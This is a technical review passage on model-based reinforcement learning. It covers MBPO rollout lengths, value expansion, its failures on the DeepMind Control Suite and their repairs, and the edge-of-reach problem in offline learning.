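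Other comparisons of rollout length disagree. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) applies branched rollouts to meta-learning, where an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. One-step rollouts mostly performed best, and longer ones tended to reduce performance. One-step branched rollouts clearly outperformed full-length ones in every environment, though the two also differed in where they started.

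In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), by contrast, longer rollouts worked better. The agents are robot policies that act on images and written instructions, and the rollouts lasted 10, 25 or 50 steps. The suggested explanation is that these robots receive a reward only when they complete the task, and a longer rollout is more likely to get that far. Hopper receives useful rewards at every step, which may be why one-step rollouts worked so well there. However, the robot experiment did not test one-step rollouts.

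### Using predictions to improve value targets

MBPO trains the agent on transitions predicted by the model. In value expansion, which Feinberg and colleagues introduced for learned models in 2018, the agent trains on real transitions and uses the model only to calculate better targets for the value function.

It starts from a real transition $(s, a, r, s')$. The current policy and the model continue from $\hat s_0 = s'$ for $H$ steps, and the target for $Q(s,a)$ becomes

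$$y_H = r + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{i+1}\hat r_i + \gamma^{H+1}V(\hat s_H),$$

leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness. With $H = 0$, this is the ordinary bootstrapping target. Each additional step replaces part of the estimated value with a predicted reward, so an error in the value function counts for less. If the value function overestimates every state by 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary target is 9.9 too high. Five perfectly predicted steps reduce the error to 9.4, and 30 steps reduce it to 7.3.

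Janner and colleagues added value expansion to SAC, using a version that also trains the value function on the states predicted along the way. The improved targets helped SAC, and a single predicted step was again surprisingly competitive with longer expansions. Adding value expansion to MBPO brought no further improvement in preliminary experiments.

Compounding error could explain why longer expansions help so little. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. They trained SAC with expansions of 0 to 30 steps on five tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and half-cheetah, and ran each experiment with nine random seeds.

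Almost all agents reached their best performance with rollouts of at most five steps, even when the model was perfect. Learning curves for the perfect and the learned model often looked very similar. In an extended study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) combined results across tasks and found that improving the targets with a perfect model raised final performance by up to about 20 percent. On four miniature Atari games, even a perfect model brought no benefit.

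*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) attributes more of the problem to model error. With a learned model, expansions beyond three or five steps reduced performance on every task except the inverted pendulum. With a perfect model, performance on most tasks improved up to five or even ten steps. But the gains levelled off at 20 to 30 steps, so model error was not the only limit.

Palenicek and colleagues tested several other explanations. Longer expansions make the targets more variable, because the policy chooses each action partly at random. But the pattern was the same with a deterministic policy, and with targets averaged over 30 rollouts. Changing the discount factor on the inverted pendulum made no difference either. A more likely explanation is that the targets needed little correction. On average, they hardly changed with the number of steps, which suggests SAC's value function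 was already quite accurate.

They also used expansion to train the policy, by calculating how each action affected the predicted return of the whole rollout. Long rollouts could harm this training even with a perfect model, so short rollouts can be preferable for reasons other than model accuracy. On half-cheetah, the gradients that train the policy became extremely large with long rollouts, and SAC often failed to learn the task.

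The agent can also extend its targets without a model, using the steps that followed in the recorded trajectory. A method called Retrace does this and gives later steps less weight if the current policy is less likely to choose the recorded actions. It performed about as well as value expansion with a learned model and, with five-step targets, ran up to 15 times faster.

This is a strong argument against using a learned model for value expansion on these tasks, but it doesn't apply directly to MBPO. Palenicek and colleagues excluded methods that, like MBPO, train on synthetic transitions, because they considered it obvious that such methods can benefit without limit from a perfect model. In Holland and colleagues' Atari experiments, however, a perfect model was of little use with one-step rollouts, and its advantage appeared only with longer ones.

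### Many updates without a model

A rival explanation for MBPO's speed is that it makes many more updates per real step than SAC, and that an agent can do this without a model if its value estimates remain stable. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea with a model-free algorithm, REDQ. REDQ extends SAC from two value functions to ten. For each update, it picks two at random and uses the lower estimate in the target. It updates the value functions 20 times per real step, using only real transitions.

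Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with SAC and MBPO on four Gym tasks. They ran MBPO with Janner and colleagues' own code and also gave it 20 updates per step. The table shows average returns over five trials:

| Task | Real steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 62,000 | 594 | 1,919 | 3,278 |
| Hopper | 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d | 150,000 | 760 | 3,308 | 3,544 |
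| Walker2d | 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant | 150,000 | 1,245 | 4,388 | 4,803 |
| Ant | 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid | 150,000 | 674 | 1,604 | 2,641 |
| Humanoid | 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

On average, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end. MBPO was ahead only on Ant at 300,000 steps. REDQ used 26 to 70 percent as many network parameters as MBPO, depending on the task, and MBPO took roughly 75 percent longer to run.

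Chen and colleagues also found that SAC handles frequent updates badly, which may reconcile these results with MBPO's test without a model, where extra updates alone barely helped SAC on Hopper. On Ant, 5 or 10 updates per step improved SAC's performance slightly, while 20 made it much worse. With 20 updates, the errors in SAC's value estimates, measured against real returns, varied widely between situations. Uneven errors are harmful because they can change which action looks best, whereas an equal error in every estimate would not. REDQ's errors remained small and nearly uniform for most of training.

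So the test without a model shows that ordinary SAC can't make good use of so many updates, but not that an agent needs a model to do so. Chen and colleagues have the better evidence on that question. Their results do not prove that MBPO's model is useless, however, because its synthetic data may stabilise learning in a different way, as synthetic data did for Voelcker and colleagues' simulated dog. Adding synthetic data to REDQ would test more directly whether a model still helps once the value estimates are stable.

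In the Atari experiments, extra updates worked well even without REDQ's ensemble. This may be because those games have at most 18 possible actions. Chen and colleagues note that errors in value estimates accumulate much more in tasks with continuous actions, such as a robot's torques.

REDQ achieved similar or better results than MBPO on these tasks without a dynamics model, so it avoids model exploitation. Like MBPO, it can still exploit errors in its value functions.

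A later replication strengthens the case that synthetic data helps on the Gym tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) wrote a faster version of MBPO and used one-step rollouts throughout. On six Gym tasks with six trials each, it learned as efficiently as the original and consistently outperformed SAC with identical settings and network architectures. If those settings include the number of updates per step, as the description suggests, this extends the comparison with a model-free agent from Hopper to all six tasks.

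The replication also suggests that the original's longer rollouts were unnecessary. The evidence comes mainly from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, because the original already used one-step rollouts on the other three tasks. The new version uses a more recent implementation of SAC, which could have offset some loss in performance from the shorter rollouts. With the same settings, however, one-step MBPO often did worse than SAC on similar tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite.

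## Why one-step rollouts failed on the DeepMind Control Suite

Errors cannot compound in one-step rollouts, so if an agent fails to learn from them, the cause must be either the individual predictions or the way the agent trains on them. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that one-step MBPO, which had consistently beaten SAC in Gym, learned nothing on several DeepMind Control Suite tasks, even though these run in the same physics simulator as the Gym tasks and feature similar robots.

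### Similar robots, different results

The first sign of this failure came from the Hopper task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared the Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper over 30 random seeds. MBPO did at least as well as SAC in Gym, but in the control suite SAC struggled and MBPO earned no reward.

The control suite's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso, and its reward per step is between 0 and 1. A fall ends the episode in Gym, but in the control suite the robot stays on the ground and gets no reward until the 1,000 steps are over. To test whether this explained the difference, Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from the Gym version. SAC's returns stayed about the same, but MBPO performed poorly, so the early ending matters to MBPO on Hopper. However, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that MBPO does relatively well on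 the control suite's Walker tasks, where episodes don't end early either.

They trained MBPO and SAC on 15 control-suite tasks, with six seeds per task and the settings that had worked in Gym. On six tasks, MBPO never outperformed a random policy, while SAC improved from the start. On the others, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or about as fast. In a follow-up, first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, they count seven complete failures instead of six: two Hopper tasks, three humanoid tasks and two tasks with a four-legged robot called Quadruped.

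Aligned Latent Models (ALM), another algorithm that trains on synthetic data, also failed on the original six tasks. It did well on them once its policy trained only on real transitions. But ALM can use rollouts of several steps, so only MBPO's failure rules out compounding error as the cause.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil write that SAC makes one update per real step and MBPO makes 20, but their list of settings gives 20 for both, so it is unclear how many SAC made. If it made only one, the extra updates could explain some of MBPO's poor performance, since Chen and colleagues found that extra updates harmed SAC on Ant.

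A further test suggests that synthetic data is the more likely cause. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the share of synthetic transitions in each training batch on one Hopper task and one humanoid task. Returns fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand, where the robot only has to stand up, even a small share severely reduced them.

### How wrong the predictions were

To compare models across tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil define the percent model error as

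$$\frac{\|\hat y - y\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \times 100,$$

where $y$ contains the true next observation and reward, and $\hat y$ contains the model's prediction of both. A model that predicted zero for everything would score exactly 100.

The error settled well below 25 percent on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 25 percent on the failing control-suite tasks and above 100 percent on the Hopper tasks among them, where by this measure the models were less accurate than always predicting zero. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured these errors on replay-buffer transitions that the model had trained on, so larger errors would be expected on the current policy's new actions.

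A low percent error would not have guaranteed good synthetic data either. Suppose the true state vector has a magnitude of 10 and the true reward is 1. A model that predicts the state perfectly but always predicts zero reward has an error of about 10 percent, well within the range of the Gym models. An agent trained on its predictions would never learn what earns a reward.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also searched for better settings, trying 174 combinations of network size, learning rate, refitting interval and similar choices in 441 training runs on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand. Some changes reduced the model's error, but none led to consistent learning. The best of the shorter runs on hopper-stand reached a return of 93 but soon fell back to nearly random performance. SAC averages about 300 on that task after the same 50,000 steps.

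### Replacing the model with the simulator

To test whether prediction error alone explained the failures, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced MBPO's learned model with a perfect one, the simulator itself, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They modified the simulator so that it could start from any state in the replay buffer and return the true outcome of the current policy's action. They ran this version on six control-suite tasks, including some where the learned model had failed completely and some where it had shown promise.

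With true transitions, the agent began to learn on tasks where it had been stuck at random performance. But on four of the six tasks, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

The first of these results shows that errors in single predictions caused the collapse to random performance, since removing them ended it. The second shows that even correct one-step predictions do not necessarily give the agent an advantage over real data. Holland and colleagues had found much the same with one-step rollouts in Atari games, so the lack of an advantage is weaker evidence of a defect in MBPO than it may appear.

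### Value estimates and resets

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also found that MBPO's value estimates were far below SAC's or close to zero on most of the failing tasks. The severe underestimation was much milder when they replaced the model's predictions with true transitions, which again suggests that the model was the problem.

Model exploitation would have inflated the estimates instead. Here, the agent mostly saw too little reward to learn which actions were worth repeating.

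Quadruped was an exception, because synthetic data increased value overestimation there. This could be a sign of exploitation, but value functions can also overestimate without a model. The cause remains uncertain because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report value estimates but don't compare predicted and real returns for each policy.

They tried two common remedies for unstable value learning. Layer normalisation in the value function partly reduced the errors, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC. They also reset networks during training, because a network trained for a long time on changing data can lose some of its ability to learn. Resetting the dynamics model every 20,000 steps made no visible difference.

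Resetting the policy and value networks at the same interval helped on some tasks. With these resets, MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on both Quadruped tasks and improved on humanoid-walk, though it still trailed SAC there. It still failed on the other tasks where it had failed without resets. But SAC with the same resets outperformed MBPO on most tasks.

### Two faults in what the model learns to predict

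In the follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced most of the failures to the model's training targets. MBPO's networks predict the change in state and the reward together with a single loss, which causes problems when these targets have very different scales.

Suppose the model's error in one velocity is 10 and the true reward is 0.1. With a squared-error loss, predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.01 to the loss, while reducing the velocity error by 1 percent removes about 2. Training will therefore do much more to improve the velocity prediction than the reward prediction. MBPO's actual loss divides each squared error by a predicted variance, so a small variance for the reward could correct the imbalance, but it evidently did not correct it enough on these tasks.

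The model's predicted rewards then collapse toward zero, and the value function learns from them. For example, a policy that earns 0.5 per step has a true value of 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If 95 percent of the training data have a reward of zero and the other 5 percent have the true reward, the average reward is 0.025. Bootstrapping then gives a value of only 2.5, assuming that both kinds of data cover the same states and actions.

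A model that predicts almost zero reward everywhere has not learned which states and actions earn more, so the small differences between its predictions are a poor guide to choosing actions. Low values alone would do little harm if every reward shrank by the same proportion, because the best action would still look best. SAC's bonus for randomness probably makes the problem worse, since it has more influence on the policy when expected rewards are tiny.

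Gym's rewards are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. A good Hopper policy there earns more than 3 per step, so the model is less likely to learn the reward poorly. MBPO's design thus relied on an unintended property of the Gym tasks.

The remedy is to rescale the targets. Before each refit, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compute the mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$ of the next states and, separately, of the rewards in the replay buffer. The model then learns

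$$\tilde y = \frac{y - m}{d}$$

instead of $y$, and the agent converts its predictions back to the original scale. An error of one standard deviation in the reward now costs as much as an error of one standard deviation in a velocity.

The second fault, surprisingly, comes from a standard technique. MBPO's model, like that of Kurutach and colleagues, predicts the change in state. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that predicting the change inflated the variance of the model's predictions on humanoid-stand. A larger variance puts sampled states further from the true state, even if the mean is right. In a state with 64 coordinates, a standard deviation of 0.1 in each puts a typical sample about 0.8 from the mean.

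Predicting the change is easier when a coordinate barely moves during one step. But some quantities, such as the velocity of a foot that hits the ground, can change abruptly. Suppose a coordinate has variance $v$ at every step and its successive values have a correlation of $q$. The variance of the change is then

$$2(1-q)\,v .$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the change is a tenth of $v$, so the change is a much narrower target than the next value. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 1.6 times $v$. A perfect network would be equally certain about either target, since it knows the old state and can convert one answer into the other. When the correlation is low, an imperfect network that predicts the change has to learn to subtract an old value that is little help in predicting the new one, and any mistake in doing so adds to its error. This may be why predicting the change backfired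 in the control suite, where time steps are longer than in Gym and a robot's state can change more between steps.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's second repair is therefore to predict the next state directly. They tested all four combinations on the seven failing tasks, with three seeds each:

| The model predicts | Original targets | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Nearly random performance | Modest improvement, returns still low |
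| Next state | Close to random performance | Strong, stable learning on five of seven tasks |

Rescaling alone stops the rewards from collapsing but leaves the synthetic states too noisy, while direct prediction without rescaling leaves the model with almost no reward to predict. With both repairs, MBPO outperformed SAC on all three Humanoid tasks and both Quadruped tasks, over six seeds. It also kept its strong performance on the six Gym tasks.

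### Why filtering by uncertainty did not help

An agent could try to avoid bad synthetic data by discarding predictions the ensemble is unsure about. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods of this kind with one-step rollouts. Masked Model-based Actor-Critic (M2AC) kept the least uncertain half of the predictions and slightly reduced each one's reward in proportion to its uncertainty. MACURA, the method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejected predictions whose uncertainty exceeded an adaptive threshold.

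Both failed with MBPO's original model and recovered once the model had the two repairs. The collapsed rewards help explain why. If every network in the ensemble has learned to predict a reward near zero, their agreement makes the false reward look trustworthy. M2AC's penalty cannot correct this error because it can only lower a reward that is already too low.

The test of MACURA is less conclusive. Its threshold was the 95th percentile of the uncertainty at the first predicted step, averaged over the rollouts so far and multiplied by a scaling factor of 5. One-step rollouts contain only these first steps, so the filter would reject very few predictions unless uncertainty rose sharply during training. The scaling factor normally varies from 0.3 to 30 between tasks, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune it exhaustively. A stricter filter might have removed some of the noisy states, but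 it could not have supplied the missing rewards.

### The remaining failures on Hopper

With the repairs, the predicted rewards on hopper-stand and hopper-hop no longer collapsed and the variance fell, but learning still stalled. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected the sensor measuring contact force on Hopper's foot, because its signal jumps when the foot touches the ground.

MBPO's model is badly suited to predicting contact forces. When it is unclear whether a foot will touch the ground in the next step, the force should be either zero or high. The model's bell curve has only one peak, so it puts the most probability between these two values, where the true force may never lie. The model also samples each coordinate independently, so it can combine a foot in the air with a high contact force, or a foot on the ground with none.

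When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the contact signal from the observations, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand. It still did worse than SAC on hopper-hop, where the robot has to leave the ground and land repeatedly.

The sensor is probably not the only difficulty, because MBPO still did worse than SAC on Hopper in the earlier experiment with true transitions, where the contact signals were correct. But it is possible to do well on the task with a learned model. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, which plans with predictions in a latent space, performs well on the control suite's Hopper even though episodes there do not end early.

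### Was the gap fundamental?

In their 2025 paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil asked whether the performance gaps were fundamental or whether modern techniques could fix them. They answered, "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot." They did not extend this conclusion to every algorithm that trains on synthetic data, and named DreamerV3 as one that succeeds in the control suite.

A follow-up by the same researchers contradicts that answer for most of the tasks where MBPO had collapsed. None of the 441 runs in the original search rescaled the targets or had the model predict the next state instead of the change in state. Bigger networks and more frequent refitting could reduce the overall error without making the model learn the reward, because training still used the same unbalanced loss.

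Voelcker and colleagues provide independent evidence that one-step synthetic data can work on these robots. Their method, MAD-TD, made eight updates per real step on the control suite's humanoid and dog tasks, with ten seeds per task. It matched or outperformed TD-MPC2 and BRO, a model-free algorithm that depends on regular resets. Adding resets to MAD-TD barely improved it. Only 5 percent of its training data were synthetic, but that small share cannot fully explain its success, since even a little synthetic data from MBPO's original model had ruined learning on humanoid-stand.

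The design of MAD-TD's model is a more likely reason. The model predicts the next latent state directly, and every coordinate of that state lies between 0 and 1, so large velocities cannot dominate the loss as they can in MBPO. It also has a separate loss for the reward and another for state errors that change the estimated value. MAD-TD therefore avoids both faults that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later found in MBPO, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell which part of the design matters most.

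The experiment with true transitions remains the best argument that MBPO has a limit beyond model error, but it is hard to reconcile with the repaired model's success. MBPO consistently beat SAC on only two of six tasks with perfect predictions, but on five of seven with the repaired model's imperfect ones. The two sets of tasks differed, which may explain much of the gap. Some prediction errors may also help, as they did in Young and colleagues' PanFlute task, or a little noise in the synthetic states may keep the value function from overfitting. Running the repaired model and the simulator on all seven tasks, with the same number of updates, would show whether more accurate predictions would still improve the agent.

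## Errors that enter where a short rollout ends

A shorter rollout contains fewer model predictions that could be wrong, but it makes the agent depend more on the value function, whose errors a policy can also exploit.

### How much the value function contributes

Write $\hat V$ for the learned value estimate and $V$ for the true value under the current policy. The target for the first state of a $k$-step rollout is then

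$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \hat r_i + \gamma^k \hat V(\hat s_k).$$

MBPO never calculates this sum, but its one-step updates pass the final value back through the rollout, so it reaches the first state with the weight $\gamma^k$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights are:

| Rollout length | Weight of the final value | Error in the first state's value if the final value is 50 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 49.5 |
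| 15 | 0.86 | 43.0 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 26.3 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 3.8 |

MBPO's Hopper schedule, from 1 to 15 steps, covers only the top two rows of the table. The table overstates the difference between those rows, because only the first transition of a 15-step rollout has a weight of 0.86. The last transition is always one step from the end, so its weight is 0.99 at any rollout length. The average weight over all 15 transitions is 0.92.

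A large weight does no harm if the value estimate is accurate. To see where an error comes from, compare the rollout with the states $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$ that the same policy would have produced in a deterministic real environment. The error in the target is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i(\hat r_i - r_i) + \gamma^k\big[V(\hat s_k) - V(s_k)\big] + \gamma^k\big[\hat V(\hat s_k) - V(\hat s_k)\big].$$

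The sum contains the model's reward errors. The middle term is also a model error, caused by predicting a final state that is better or worse than the real one. Only the last term is an error of the value function. Suppose a 15-step rollout predicts every reward correctly but ends in a state worth 60, while the real robot would have reached one worth 50. If the value function assigns 100 to the predicted state and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 43 too high. The model contributes 8.6 of that error and the value function contributes 34.4.

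A policy exploits the model when false predicted rewards or states raise the policy's estimated return. It can also exploit the value function, whose error at the end of the rollout can be large even if the model is perfect.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot act in the environment during training. This is attractive in fields such as healthcare, where trial and error could hurt someone, but it removes the usual way of correcting a wrong value estimate.

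The bootstrapping target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$ still depends on the current policy's action $a'$. If the data contain no example of $a'$ in a state like $s'$, no update corrects $Q(s', a')$. When that value is too high, the policy shifts towards $a'$ and the error spreads to other states. An online agent would eventually try such an action, receive a lower reward than predicted, and correct the estimate.

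A dynamics model seems to solve this problem, because the agent can simulate the missing action. Offline methods such as MOPO therefore use MBPO's loop without the real steps. They fit a model to the dataset, start short rollouts from recorded states and train SAC on the predictions. This doesn't work on its own. The developers of these methods blamed model error, so they subtract a penalty from each predicted reward,

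$$\hat r - \lambda\, U(s,a),$$

where $U$ measures the model's uncertainty, often through the disagreement of an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that model error was mostly the wrong explanation for these methods' failures. The agent can use the model to try new actions in states where it has steps left, but a short rollout can end in a state where the agent never acts.

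### States that rollouts reach but never leave

A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in $k$ steps from the dataset's states but no policy can reach it in fewer. This excludes the recorded states, because rollouts start there. With a probabilistic model, almost any state has some chance of appearing early, so Sims and colleagues require only that reaching it in fewer than $k$ steps be very unlikely.

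Imagine a corridor with four squares, A, B, C and D. At each step, the agent can wait or move one square to the right. Waiting in A earns 0.1, and nothing else earns anything. The dataset contains only the states A and B, and rollouts last two steps. If the policy always moves right, the rollouts produce these transitions:

| Start | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | A → B | B → C |
| B | B → C | C → D |

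D appears only as a next state. The agent uses D's value in the target for C but never updates it, because every rollout that reaches D ends there.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting in A forever is worth 10, and D is worth 0. But suppose the value function initially assigns D an arbitrary value of 20. The updates then give C a value of $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$, B a value of 19.6, and moving right from A a value of 19.4. The agent now moves right instead of waiting, and its true return falls from 10 to 0. The model is accurate, and more rollouts of the same kind would not change the result.

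A is three steps from D, although the rollouts last only two. The error reaches A because the rollouts overlap. The second rollout raises the value of B, and the first uses B's value as a target. Sims and colleagues prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the final state's value adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the value at step $t$ of the same rollout. Overlapping rollouts can then carry the error to much of the state space.

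If the agent stored its values in a table, D's value would stay at 20 and the damage would be limited. In a neural network, values share parameters, so raising the value of C can also raise the value of the similar state D. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes this drift in values that the agent never updates directly. If the network always puts D 2 percent above C, each update multiplies C's value by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$. After 1,000 updates, C's value is about 17,000 times as high. If D were only half a percent above C, the factor would be about 0.995 and the values would shrink.

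### Offline learning with a perfect model

If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. Sims and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, by replacing the learned model with the simulator. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Its "medium" datasets come from a partly trained policy, its "mixed" datasets come from an agent's replay buffer, and its "medium-expert" datasets combine medium and expert data.

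A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and the methods all become the same algorithm. The table uses MOBILE, one of the strongest of these methods, and averages results over six seeds. The last column shows results for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
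| Half-cheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

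MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell by about a third on a sixth. It mostly kept its score on the three half-cheetah datasets, so the claim in the paper's abstract that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong. Rollout length may partly explain the difference. RAVL used five-step rollouts on half-cheetah and one-step rollouts on the other six datasets. If MOBILE used the same lengths, its worst results all came from one-step rollouts.

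In this test, making the predictions exact also removes the penalty, and the missing penalty is the more likely cause of the collapse. The values also exploded on Walker2d medium-expert with a learned model and no penalty. A better model is therefore probably harmful here only because it removes a penalty that the agent still needs.

Sims and colleagues also checked whether false rewards could explain the exploding values, which passed $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value that high would require an average reward of $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the model stayed below 10 and were no higher than those in the real environment. They averaged 4.89 in the model and 5.01 in the real environment on half-cheetah medium, and 3.96 in both on Walker2d medium-expert.

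False states cannot explain such values either. If no reward exceeds 10, no state is truly worth more than 1,000, so the middle term of the error formula cannot come close to $10^{10}$. Only the value function's error can grow that large. A faulty model might still lead rollouts into states that the value function overestimates, but the collapse can also happen without a faulty model, as the runs with true dynamics show.

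The most direct evidence comes from a much simpler environment, where an agent moves a point across a plane. The dynamics are exact. Rollouts start inside a square and last 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Returns rose for the first 25 epochs. The policy then began to target states and actions it had never sampled, and after about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. By the end, it moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward.

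Sims and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced the value estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. This changed the values of only 0.4 percent of the states seen during training, and the agent learned the task. So in this environment, the edge-of-reach states caused the failure. On D4RL, where the correct values are not available, the evidence is indirect.

### Training on the lowest of many estimates

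Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) drops the penalty on model uncertainty and makes the value function cautious instead. It trains $N$ value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s', a').$$

The value functions largely agree in states that the agent trains on, so taking the minimum changes little there, but nothing forces them to agree in edge-of-reach states. Suppose the estimates average 50 in both kinds of state and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in a familiar state and 20 in an edge-of-reach state. The lowest of ten estimates then averages about 48.5 in the familiar state and 19 in the edge-of-reach state, which removes the policy's incentive to seek out edge-of-reach states. An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions diverse, because if all ten shared an overestimate, their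 minimum would be too high as well.

On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. This small difference suggests that model error was not the main obstacle on these tasks. Across all 12 datasets, including three collected with random policies, RAVL averaged 77.3 with learned models, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0.

RAVL takes its cautious targets from EDAC, a model-free offline algorithm that averaged 76.0. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so its value functions give conflicting estimates for any action that differs much from those in the data, and its policy has to stay close to the recorded actions. RAVL also trains on the current policy's actions in the model, so mainly the states at the end of rollouts remain unfamiliar. Its policy can therefore move further from the recorded actions, which may explain why it scored higher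 than EDAC on half-cheetah mixed, 74.9 compared with 61.3.

RAVL still needs tuning. On half-cheetah mixed, changing the strength of the diversity term lowered its score from 74.9 to 61.7, about the same as EDAC's. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't find the best setting by testing in the real environment.

If edge-of-reach states are the real problem, the success of penalties on model uncertainty needs an explanation. Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties helped by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain. MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately with the disagreement between RAVL's value functions, with coefficients of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The penalties probably helped in other ways too. On a benchmark where the agent sees only images, Sims and colleagues kept an uncertainty penalty alongside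 RAVL because it improved the results.

### Later offline tests

Ni and colleagues found the same kind of failure with learned models and a different algorithm. Their agent uses no uncertainty penalty but stops a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. When they lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier, estimated values rose far above actual performance, and scores often fell to nearly zero. Their remedy is to make rollouts much longer, so that the value estimated at the end counts for less.

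They also adapt the proof by Sims and colleagues to their own agent, whose value estimates depend on everything it has observed so far, not just on the current state. If each update misses its target by at most $\delta$ and the final value is wrong by $\epsilon$, the error in the first value after $H$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\delta + \gamma^H\epsilon.$$

The bound applies to the difference between the estimate and the policy's true value *in the model*, so it leaves out the compounding error that makes long rollouts risky.

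Short targets can also lead to value errors without any edge-of-reach states. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) points out that short targets require many biased updates in a row, whose errors accumulate over a long task. If every update adds 0.1 too much, values end up 10 too high with one-step targets at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 1 too high with ten-step targets. Longer rollouts don't reduce this accumulation in MBPO, because it bootstraps after every predicted step regardless of rollout length.

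### When the agent can visit the doubtful states

An online agent in the corridor would soon walk to D and find no reward there. The visit would also add D to the replay buffer, so later rollouts could start from D, which would no longer be edge-of-reach. The overestimate might even help by making the agent explore. Sims and colleagues leave this possible effect on exploration to future work.

The correction is not immediate. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, so if the robot needs 500 steps to reach an overvalued state, the false value can spread through 10,000 to 20,000 updates first. Still, in the closest online counterpart to the D4RL test, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave MBPO a perfect model on the DeepMind Control Suite, and one-step rollouts raised the agent above random performance instead of causing a collapse. The two tests used different tasks, so the contrast only suggests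 a difference between offline and online learning.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is a better-controlled test of what interaction contributes, though without a dynamics model. Two identical agents learn from the same stream of experience from Atari games, but only one chooses the actions. The passive agent generally fails to learn properly from data that are sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. Unlike the active agent, the passive agent can't choose to test the actions it overvalues and has to wait for the other to try them.

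An agent cannot correct its value estimate for an impossible state through interaction, because it can never visit that state. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in online agents in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. If a faulty model predicts the Hopper robot with its foot below the floor, the value function still assigns a number to that posture, and the agent may use that number as a target for a real state. The error comes from both the model, which predicts the impossible state, and the value function, which rates it highly.

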